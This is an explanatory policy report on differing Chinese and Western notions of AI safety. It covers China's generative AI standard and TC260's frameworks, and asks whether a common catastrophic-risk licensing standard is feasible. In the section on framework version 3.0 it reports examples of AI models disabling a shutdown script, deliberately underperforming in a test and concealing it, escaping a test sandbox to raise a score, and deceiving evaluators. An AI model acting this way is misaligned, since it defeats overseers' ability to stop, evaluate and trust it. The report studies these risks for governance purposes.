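# Differing national ideas of AI safety and the prospects for a common licensing standard

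## What is a common licensing standard, and what does "safety" mean in it?

A common licensing standard for artificial intelligence (AI) would be one set of requirements that developers from several states must meet to be allowed to build or release the most capable models. As of December 2026, no such standard exists, only proposals for one. China's technical standards treat political content, social order and technical reliability as parts of safety. Most Western frameworks (the European Union's code of practice, US state laws on the most capable models and developers' own safety policies) focus on catastrophic misuse and on systems that escape human control. States could try to get around this difference with a catastrophic-only standard, which would cover risks of mass harm and leave everything else to national law. Can states that disagree about safety in general agree on a standard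 for catastrophe alone?

### What a licence would require

Licensing sets requirements for a company before its product causes harm, whereas under liability law a court makes the company pay afterwards. A licensed AI company first registers with a public body, then follows set practices while it trains and deploys a model. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, explained that support for licensing "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, comes from a worry that some harms would be too severe to leave to the courts.

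Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, divided the making of a frontier model into three stages, and a regulator could require a licence at any of them. A company first assembles thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, then trains the model there, and finally deploys it, either through a website or by publishing the whole model for anyone to download. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could instead issue a single licence at the outset and attach conditions to it. Smith advised against licensing deployment alone, because a rival state could steal a model from a badly guarded data centre before its maker released it.

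A licensed developer would have to guard its model against theft, test it for dangerous abilities during training and before public release, and monitor it afterwards. Testing is the weak point. In January 2024, Smith thought the science of evaluating AI models was in its infancy, and in October 2025, Sheehan and Singer still found it relatively immature, in China and elsewhere, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

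### From national licences to a common one

So far, governments have moved towards licensing only at the national level, and the process has been messy. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invited developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly declined to authorise any mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic. The resulting worldwide outage lasted 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

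Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued in August that such steps together amount to licensing. Its other main example was OpenAI, which limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for clearance before a broad release. Outsiders cannot check what rules officials apply, because the government has kept its framework secret. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed some of what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a good deal for a common standard. A Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would give the practice a legal basis. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported on December 4 that it would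 require approval before a company could release an advanced model. China has its own pre-launch requirement, called filing, in which the authorities assess and register a public generative AI service.

If several states are to share such rules, they must decide who certifies whom. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed that governments oversee their own companies, while an International AI Organization certifies states after checking that their regulations and oversight meet agreed minimum standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified places, and could also stop selling specialised chips to those places. The model comes partly from civil aviation and shipping, where international bodies already harmonise national rules. It appeals to rivals because international inspectors would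 not have to enter companies' laboratories and learn their secrets.

The plan also has a large precondition, since Trager and colleagues meant it for cases where states already agree sufficiently on minimum standards. However, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short account of the plan from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested that a very partial consensus among a few major players would be enough to start.

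Other proposals give licensing power to national regulators. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that they approve models in advance, while an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency harmonises and monitors their work. The campaign group ControlAI wants them to license developers whose models exceed certain thresholds of computing power and general ability. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts proposals for international bodies into seven types, only one of which is enforcing standards.

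### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Engineers who write in English distinguish the two. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to the people and things around it through a fault, a design error or a foreseeable user mistake, while security concerns the harm attackers may do to the system.

The difference between safety and security is easily lost in Chinese documents because *anquan* (安全) can mean either. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("not all *anquan* is the same"), illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. Suppose its makers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. That argument can fail if an attacker plants a false software update. Reviewers who read only that there is an "*anquan* problem" may recheck the list of hazards and never ask how the car verifies its updates. Zhao, who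 works at Wuhan University, wants engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to mark a greater policy emphasis on national security and criminal misuse, but the usual Chinese translation would hide the change.

Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they choose differently. China's main standard for generative AI has "security" in the English title its drafters gave it. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, mostly uses "safety". The translators explain in a note that they chose it because the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), which translates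 an earlier draft of the same standard, uses both words. Its chapter on training data "security" opens with a section on data source "safety". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese white paper on AI uses "security" even in a passage about Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, where most English speakers would expect "safety".

Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, used "safety" because the official English version of the Chinese document they were examining did. But they warned that the Chinese word *anquan* often mixes the extreme risks that "AI safety" brings to mind abroad with a much broader range of Chinese concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to politically sensitive content.

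That last concern is called content security, the Chinese requirement that AI systems neither learn from nor produce politically or socially prohibited material. Neither "safety" nor "security" describes it well, since a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party has not malfunctioned or been hacked. Zhao's glossary has no entry for content security, though Zhao does count social order among the things that security engineering protects. CSET, introducing the 2024 draft, judged that the draft's main purpose was to stop AI systems from generating what the Party finds objectionable, from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. That judgment is in tension with the translators' own note about accidents, though probably no single English word would have worked.

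The ambiguity has already led to disagreement over how close the two sides are. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urged caution about that belief. Its example of an "imagined convergence" was an AI safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024 and released in Chinese and English. English readers can recognise every word of such a pledge and still misunderstand what the companies have promised.

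### Who sets the Chinese rules, and what the Western terms mean

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It runs the filing system and guides the AI work of National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts most of China's AI safety standards. Because the CAC guides it, the committee was always likely to treat prohibited content as a safety issue. Sheehan and Singer concluded that control over politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules up to October 2025. They also found that the CAC and TC260 were paying more attention, in non-binding guidance, to weapons and the loss of human control.

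Most Western frameworks begin with those two subjects. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage through weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned model may still be easy to switch off, in which case it is a faulty product but not a catastrophe. The danger grows when the model is also capable enough to resist correction.

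Catastrophic risk is only part of AI risk. According to the Center for American Progress's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report divides AI risks into three categories: misuse, malfunctions (which include misalignment and loss of control) and systemic risks such as mass job displacement. A standard limited to catastrophic risk would cover the most serious cases of misuse and malfunction, and leave systemic risks and content security to national governments.

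### The four parts of a standard

A licensing standard has to specify which harms it covers, at what level it applies, how compliance is tested and what happens after a failure. Countries that define safety differently can disagree on each of these points. For example, they might disagree about whether a chatbot is safe if it refuses all help with nerve agents but readily writes a case for ending one-party rule in China.

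*Harms.* A Chinese regulator would probably consider the political answer a safety failure. The risk list in the 2024 draft opens with violations of "socialist core values", and the first item is incitement to subvert state power. Most Western frameworks would treat the answer as ordinary speech, and only the refusal about nerve agents would count as a safety matter. However, CSET pointed out that several of the more than 30 risks in an earlier version of the Chinese list, from February 2024, are widely recognised abroad, such as algorithmic bias and the leaking of personal information. Trager and colleagues left open which harms their own scheme would cover, and made agreement on the types of risk one of the first milestones for negotiators.

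The *level* is the size, ability or use that brings a model or a company under the rules. China's 2025 standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so it covers the chatbot because the chatbot talks to the Chinese public, even if its abilities are modest. Under the American order, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered" based on their advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that let only its own staff use a powerful hacking model could therefore fall under the American order but not the Chinese standard.

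Concerns about content and concerns about catastrophe call for different tests. Content can be counted, and the 2024 draft barred developers from using any data source in which more than 5% of the material was illegal or "unhealthy". Testing for catastrophic risk means finding out what a model can do at its worst, so GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* called for developers to determine whether a model has dangerous capabilities or is insufficiently controllable. The chatbot could pass a safety test on nerve agents and fail one on politics, and another model could do the reverse. A small failure rate may be tolerable for rude or seditious text, but even one working recipe for a nerve agent is too many.

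The penalty for failing a standard determines how much its other features matter. Under a national scheme, a chatbot's developer might lose a launch, or a few weeks of business, as Anthropic did in June. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, a whole country could lose access to chips and markets. If that plan covered content security, the United States might lose its certificate because American chatbots discuss Chinese politics freely, and it is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to that. The United States could impose political conditions too. The Center for American Progress warned that the Trump administration, which has already issued an order against "woke AI", could secretly require changes to a model's political output before allowing its release.

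## What must a generative AI service do to meet China's safety standard?

To meet China's main standard for generative AI, a company has to screen its training data, test what its model produces, and run the service under rules about users, complaints and children. The authorities issued the standard, GB/T 45654-2025, on April 25, 2025, and it took effect on November 1. Nearly all of its numerical tests concern content, and none measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.

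### Who wrote the standard and whom it covers

The standard grew out of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), better known as TC260-003. Both list the same 31 risks and set nearly the same numerical limits. TC260 published the earlier text in February 2024 as a "technical document", which is quicker to issue than a national standard. According to SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements*, a report from a European standards office in China, companies urgently needed to know how to comply with a regulation in force since the previous August.

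SESEC found no European company among the main drafters, and a few foreign companies raised objections at closed-door briefings. TC260 then invited companies to help draft the national standard, which gave foreign companies another chance to take part. All the drafters listed in the final text are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. A common licensing standard that borrowed from this text would start with rules that American and European developers had little part in writing.

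The standard's focus on services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people comes from Article 17 of the regulation behind it, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Measures do not define such services, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the filing rules apply to every AI service open to the public. That includes chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces (which let other companies' software use a model), even when the developer is foreign.

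Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, regardless of how capable their models are.

### The 31 risks

Appendix A of the standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Companies use the list to filter training data, write test questions and mark a model's answers, so the tests barely cover dangers that are not on it.

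| Group | Number of risks | What the group contains |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power; harming national security, interests or image; inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; anything else the law prohibits |
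| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopoly or unfair competition; other violations |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering physical or mental health; using a person's likeness without permission; defaming reputation; defaming honour; invading privacy; misusing personal information; other violations |
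| Failures in services that need extra safety | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content that is not grossly wrong but is of no help to the user |

The risk groups follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures almost item by item, which explains why trade secrets and bad medical advice are on the same list as subversion. A company needs at least 50 test questions for each risk involving "socialist core values" or discrimination, but only 20 for each of the others.

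None of the 31 entries names mass-casualty weapons, offensive hacking or loss of control. For weapons, the nearest entries are promoting terrorism or extremism, harming national security, and endangering another person's health. An assessor could probably fail an answer containing a nerve agent recipe under any of these, or under the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit. But the standard doesn't require anyone to ask the model for such a recipe. A company would have enough questions even if all 50 on terrorism and extremism were about propaganda.

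The list covers hacking less directly. No entry mentions instructions for a cyberattack, though an assessor might treat them as illegal content or as a threat to national security. The standard's main text requires companies to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves) and to watch for malicious inputs, but those rules protect the model from attackers, not the people an attacker might use it against.

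Loss of control has no close match in the standard. The closest entries are the two on inaccurate and unhelpful content, which apply to services such as automatic control, medical information and critical infrastructure. These entries cover bad answers but not a system that resists correction.

The general provisions of TC260's 2024 document required providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document included no test or numerical threshold for these requirements, so it would have been hard for a company to fail them. The 2025 standard omits them, and TC260 now deals with such risks in its non-binding safety frameworks.

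### Training data

A company has to check each source of training data, such as a website, a data supplier or an open-source dataset, both before and after collecting from it. In each check, no more than 5% of a sample may be "illegal and unhealthy" material, a limit the 2024 draft already contained. "Illegal and unhealthy" mainly means material containing one of the 29 risks in the first four groups, so a source with many unintentional errors can pass.

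A source that passes may still contain plenty of prohibited material, so the company then has to filter everything it collected. Appendix B of the standard explains how to check the result:

- People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items for each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks.
- Software examines at least a tenth of all the data, using keywords and classifiers (models that sort material into categories), and at least 98% must be clean.

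Human reviewers could therefore find prohibited material in 160 of 4,000 items and still approve the data. The standard does not explain why the limit is stricter for software checks, but the reason may be that keywords and classifiers miss things that people notice.

The privacy rules are stricter. Companies need consent, or another legal basis, before they train on personal information, and separate consent for sensitive kinds. Reviewers again draw at least 4,000 items, but a single item of personal information without a legal basis is enough to fail. That would be very hard to meet for any company that collects text from the open web. CSET noted that the final standard has much more detail on personal information and copyright than the earlier draft. CSET was also unsure how far the authorities could enforce the more stringent measures, given the "cutthroat competition" and rapid release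 of new models in the Chinese AI industry.

Companies must also use several sources for each language and type of data. If they use foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, they must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The standard sets no ratio, so the assessor largely decides what counts as reasonable. The people who label training examples must receive safety training and pass an assessment, and at least one other person must approve every label used to train a model on safety.

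### How a model passes the output test

The best-known number in the standard is the 90% "qualified rate", the share of sampled outputs that must contain none of the 31 risks.

The company first writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The bank must cover every language and medium the service offers, and the company must update it at least once a month. Assessors then put at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model and have people judge the answers. They also run a test of the same size in which software judges the answers. At least 90% of the answers must pass in each test.

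Suppose that human reviewers examine 1,000 answers from a new chatbot and find a listed risk in 92 of them. The other 908 are clean:

pass rate = (1,000 − 92) / 1,000 = 90.8%

The service passes this test. With nine more bad answers, it would have scored 89.9% and failed.

A failure rate of one in eleven on the test probably overstates how often the chatbot's everyday answers would break the rules. The company writes the test questions around the 31 risks, so they are much more provocative than what most people type. The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. If a finished service adds filters, its users would see fewer of the bad answers.

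Chance also affects the result. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true pass rate of 89% would still pass about one time in six.

A bigger limitation for anyone worried about catastrophe is that every failure counts equally. A defamatory joke and a call to overthrow the state each lower the model's score by a tenth of a percentage point, and working instructions for a weapon would lower it by the same amount, if someone asked for them.

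### Questions a model must refuse, and questions it must answer

To meet the standard, companies must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or plainly meant to draw out illegal material, and they must answer all others. A model that refused every question would therefore fail, even though it would produce no prohibited content.

Each company therefore writes two more banks of at least 500 questions. One contains questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each risk involving "socialist core values" or discrimination. The other contains questions that it must not refuse, on topics including China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. If they draw 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 from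 the first bank and no more than 15 from the second.

A chatbot must answer questions about China's political system without harming the national image or undermining social stability. A company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese politics. The one exception is for specialised models. A medical chatbot, for example, need not answer questions about history, but the company must then include history among the subjects the chatbot refuses.

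Companies must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under "socialist core values" and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so companies choose how to distribute the rest. The library does not have to cover privacy, trade secrets or defamation.

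A model that did well on everything else could probably pass both tests while failing every question about inciting subversion, if the company wrote only the minimum number of them. That minimum is 50 of the 2,000 questions in the output bank and 20 of the 500 that the model should refuse, so failing them all would lower the pass rate by about 2.5 points and the refusal rate by 4. A Chinese regulator seems very unlikely to approve such a model. The percentages are only a minimum for launching. Whatever the pass rate, the Interim Measures separately require providers to stop and remove illegal content when they discover it, retrain the model and report to the authorities.

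### Running the service

After testing the model, the company must meet many rules about the service itself. It must explain on its homepage whom the service suits and what its limitations are. Users must have an option, within about four clicks of the main screen, to stop the company from training on what they type. The company must handle complaints, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and either keep children out or give their guardians controls to prevent overuse. It must reassess safety after an important update to the model.

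Some of these rules have loosened. TC260's 2024 document called for measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard keeps suspension but lets each company choose the threshold and announce it.

Other rules are new, such as those for models that run on phones or other devices. The company cannot monitor these models from its own servers, so the device must review content with a keyword library and keep safety logs that it can upload or export.

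Services for critical infrastructure, automatic control or medical information need protection "appropriate to the level of risk". This is the closest the service rules come to addressing physical danger, and they do not specify what the protection should be.

### From recommended standard to condition of launch

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and no law requires companies to follow a recommended standard simply because it exists. The standard's two appendices, which contain the list of risks and the test methods, are both marked "for reference", whereas the list of risks in the 2024 document was "normative".

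Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and complete a filing, but it does not explain what a good assessment looks like. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* described how this gap gave TC260-003 its influence. The document was not legally enforceable, but regulators supported it, and it was the only detailed guide to an assessment that companies could not avoid. The 2025 standard now plays that role. Pi and colleagues call it a "de facto compliance benchmark" for filing large models, and *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, treats it as something that providers must satisfy. The same paper reports that China is developing a mandatory standard for agent applications, which may bind providers directly.

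A company that wants to launch a chatbot first submits a security self-assessment to the local office of the CAC, along with its service agreement, data-labelling rules, keyword list and test questions. Pi and colleagues found that local officials then go through rounds of consultation and testing with the company, although no law explicitly provides for this. If the filing succeeds, the service receives a number, which the company must display with the model's name.

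Under the 2024 document, the company could carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else. If it did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person in charge of the legality check had to sign the report. The company could depart from a requirement if it proved that its own method was equally safe. It could also report that it met the requirements only in part, provided it explained how it would meet the rest.

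Apps that only call a filed model through a programming interface go through a lighter procedure, called registration, with the local office. This puts foreign models at a disadvantage. TC260's 2024 document barred companies from building public services on another company's model unless that model had been filed. Geopolitechs predicted that strict enforcement would hurt the many Chinese start-ups then using Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta. The 2025 standard does not repeat the ban, but the lighter procedure is still open only to apps that use filed models.

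### What enforcement looks like

By October 31, 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registrations for another 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's November 20 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 133 services filed in September and October included three that run on phones. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446).

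The consequences of launching without a filing can include forced takedowns, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability, according to Pi and colleagues. Some app stores now refuse new apps that have no filing number. If a service based outside the mainland breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked. Shenzhen also rewards compliance, offering companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register.

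Regulators do act against services that skip the procedure. In 2025, Shanghai's regulator took down about 2,700 AI agents in a campaign that had unregistered AI services as one of its six targets, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). A larger national campaign began in April 2026, and failure to file or register was the first problem on its official list. By July, regulators had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and removed nine open-source datasets, according to the CAC's statement on the first phase, published in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Officials did not say how many of the 14,000 had failed to file.

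The same statement contains some evidence that regulators check more than paperwork. In Zhejiang province, they had companies fix weaknesses in training data and content review and run frequent repeat tests. The statement mentions offensive hacking once, when the CAC credits the developer MiniMax with blocking people who tried to write viruses and phishing software.

The second phase was about what people publish with AI. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), the CAC's September statement, reports 5.61 million deleted items and 49,000 penalised accounts. Its cases included fake disaster scenes, celebrities' faces on vulgar videos, trashy remakes of *Journey to the West*, and chatbot characters that produced pornography. None involved weapons or operators losing control of an AI system.

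It is much harder to tell how strictly regulators apply the tests themselves. Pi and colleagues doubted that officials could fully verify such detailed submissions, but could not observe how they tried. CSET also had doubts about enforcement, because a company that releases new models quickly has to repeat its safety assessment after every important update. The authorities publish little more than each service's name, maker, purpose and number. A foreign government could not find out from public records whether a Chinese model had scored 90.1% or 99%, or whether anyone outside the company had checked.

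## How far do Chinese frameworks cover catastrophic risk?

China's main standard for generative AI has no test for weapons, hacking or loss of control, but TC260 has written about all three elsewhere. Every September since 2024, it has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the risks of AI and suggests ways to reduce them. It covers many of the dangers that worry Western governments, often in strong terms, but no company has to follow it. TC260 has begun to turn parts of the framework into standards, which so far mostly cover content, data and everyday faults.

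### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already covered catastrophic risk. It warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that a future system might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, described this as a "substantial treatment" of frontier risks.

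Version 2.0, released on September 15, 2025, explained the weapons risk in more detail. It warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Terrorists might obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. One proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. A model could still look this material up, so a developer would need other safeguards too.

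An appendix to version 2.0 listed human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. Under that principle, people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should consider circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer reported that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to existential risk one of the most important changes in the new version.

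Sheehan and Singer also said that version 2.0 contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, which anyone can download and modify. A flaw in an open model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. Sheehan and Singer thought the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it was only to assess the spread of such flaws more thoroughly.

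Version 2.0 also introduced risk grades based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. This approach probably suits a hospital chatbot better than an unreleased frontier model. A developer's most capable model may have only a few hundred users, all of them staff. It would then score low on how widely it is used, even if its theft could be disastrous.

### What version 3.0 added

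TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, 2026, at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week. The CAC's data and technology centre helped write it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that models already show a self-accelerating trend of learning, optimising and recursively improving on their own. It calls for attention to whether the speed and direction of this progress will go beyond what humans can predict and control.

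The main text describes how a model might misbehave while trying to finish a task. It might take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards or refuse a user's instructions. It might also deceive the people who evaluate it, or hide what it can do. The drafters give examples from industry reports, without naming the models:

- A model kept working after a user told it to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
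- A model recognised that it was in a test, did worse on purpose and concealed what it had done.
- A model broke out of an isolated test environment and into real systems outside, in order to raise its score.

These examples raise doubts about China's own tests. The 90% pass rate in the 2025 standard is informative only if a model answers an assessor's questions roughly as it would answer a user's. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that deceptive behaviour makes it harder to trust safety evaluations, but the 2025 standard has no test for deception.

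Version 3.0 has a separate section on cyberattack. Attackers with little skill can now order a complex attack in plain language, and might build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. Defences that depend on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt. The section also covers the risk that an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, could choose to attack a computer system while doing a legitimate job. In a severe case, it could cause a large-scale incident without warning. A developer could not prevent this just by screening out malicious customers, because there would be no human attacker.

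Agents get more space than before, and the longest of the three appendices is a framework for managing agent risks. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the new emphasis by saying that what agents do in virtual space now has effects in the physical world. Most of the specific faults in the section on agents are ordinary security problems. An agent may have too many permissions, misunderstand what a user wants, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or act on a corrupted memory.

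TC260 sees faults in both open and closed models. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and its developer cannot repair every copy. Outsiders cannot easily audit a closed model's safety rules, and users cannot adjust them. TC260 had little reason to single out open models, since Chinese companies make the best ones. Version 3.0 does rule out certain ways of downloading and using open models, according to an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

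In practice, the government has let companies publish very capable models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concluded that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

### Development first, and chips as a safety issue

In version 3.0, TC260 calls for active study of "consensus norms" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Studying norms commits nobody to adopting them, but such norms could take the form of a common licensing standard limited to catastrophic risks. A Chinese negotiator who wanted to discuss such a standard could cite this phrase.

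In the same passage, the drafters still call AI innovation and development the "first priority". They also ask regulators to tolerate mistakes in new technology, for example by letting companies try it out under supervision, and to act promptly against risks to the public, national security or human survival. A licensing authority would have to choose between these aims whenever a commercially important model failed a safety test.

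Version 3.0 also lists export controls as a safety risk. Under supply chain security, the drafters accuse "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to hold back others' development and maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain. China could lose access to chips, software, tools and services. The drafters do not name the United States, but they can hardly have had anyone else chiefly in mind. (By late October, China had new AI export controls of its own, AI Safety in China reported.)

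Trager and colleagues propose letting states enforce safety rules by withholding chips, but TC260 lists such restrictions as a threat to safety themselves. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, several Chinese experts also argued that American restrictions on computing power can undermine safety.

### What "non-binding" means

Companies are not legally required to follow the framework. DataGuidance's *China* described version 1.0 as neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard. It therefore ranks below even the recommended standard for chatbots. Wen told state television that regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they oversee companies, though it is not mandatory either.

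Non-binding documents can still strongly influence companies in China. Companies followed TC260's 2024 document on generative AI because it helped them through the filing process. The framework's warnings about catastrophe are not tied to a comparable procedure. The filing rules do not require a developer to show that its model cannot help someone make a pathogen, so companies have no practical need for guidance on how to show it.

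Officials intend the framework to lead to checks. Li Yangchun works at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the same broadcaster that much of the testing is still missing, and that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Without routine guardrail tests, China would struggle to enforce a limit on weapons knowledge.

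### Which parts have become standards

Sheehan and Singer compared version 2.0 to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. They expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards and other regulatory tools much faster than the United States, and on some subjects it has.

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. By October, standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect, and the main one is mandatory. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks, and the same month it issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. AI Safety in China noted that these guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, although the reporting channels they set up could eventually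 help in a catastrophe.

TC260 now has a working group for AI safety standards. Its priorities for 2026, as AI Safety in China listed them, are:

- classifying and grading the risks of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- AI services that imitate human companionship
- the safety of agents
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

Work on guardrails or agents could reduce catastrophic risks, but none of the six priorities explicitly mentions those risks. In May 2026, more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations met in Shanghai and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

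Standards for agents are the most likely to address loss of control. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight such standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report is mainly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but it also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. China is developing a mandatory standard for agent applications that could require such measures.

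TC260 does not appear to have issued any standard, draft or final, that limits how much a model may help with weapons or how far it may resist human control. If Chinese officials joined talks now on a standard covering only catastrophic risks, they could bring a list of dangers but no tested thresholds of their own.

### Work outside TC260

Other Chinese institutions have gone further. In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that works much like an American developer's safety policy. It sets capability thresholds for dangers including cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend its development or deployment. The laboratory tested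 leading models that summer and found none that crossed a red line.

More recent results are worse. Concordia also monitors frontier models, and the headlines in AI Safety in China give its main findings for 2026. In May, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. No Chinese rule requires a developer to act when its model crosses that threshold.

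The laboratory has some influence on official standards. Its director, Zhou Bowen, urged the first meeting of TC260's new working group in March 2026 to anticipate frontier risks. Zhou also suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, AI Safety in China reported. A common licensing standard would need an arrangement like this for governments to accept tests done in a rival state.

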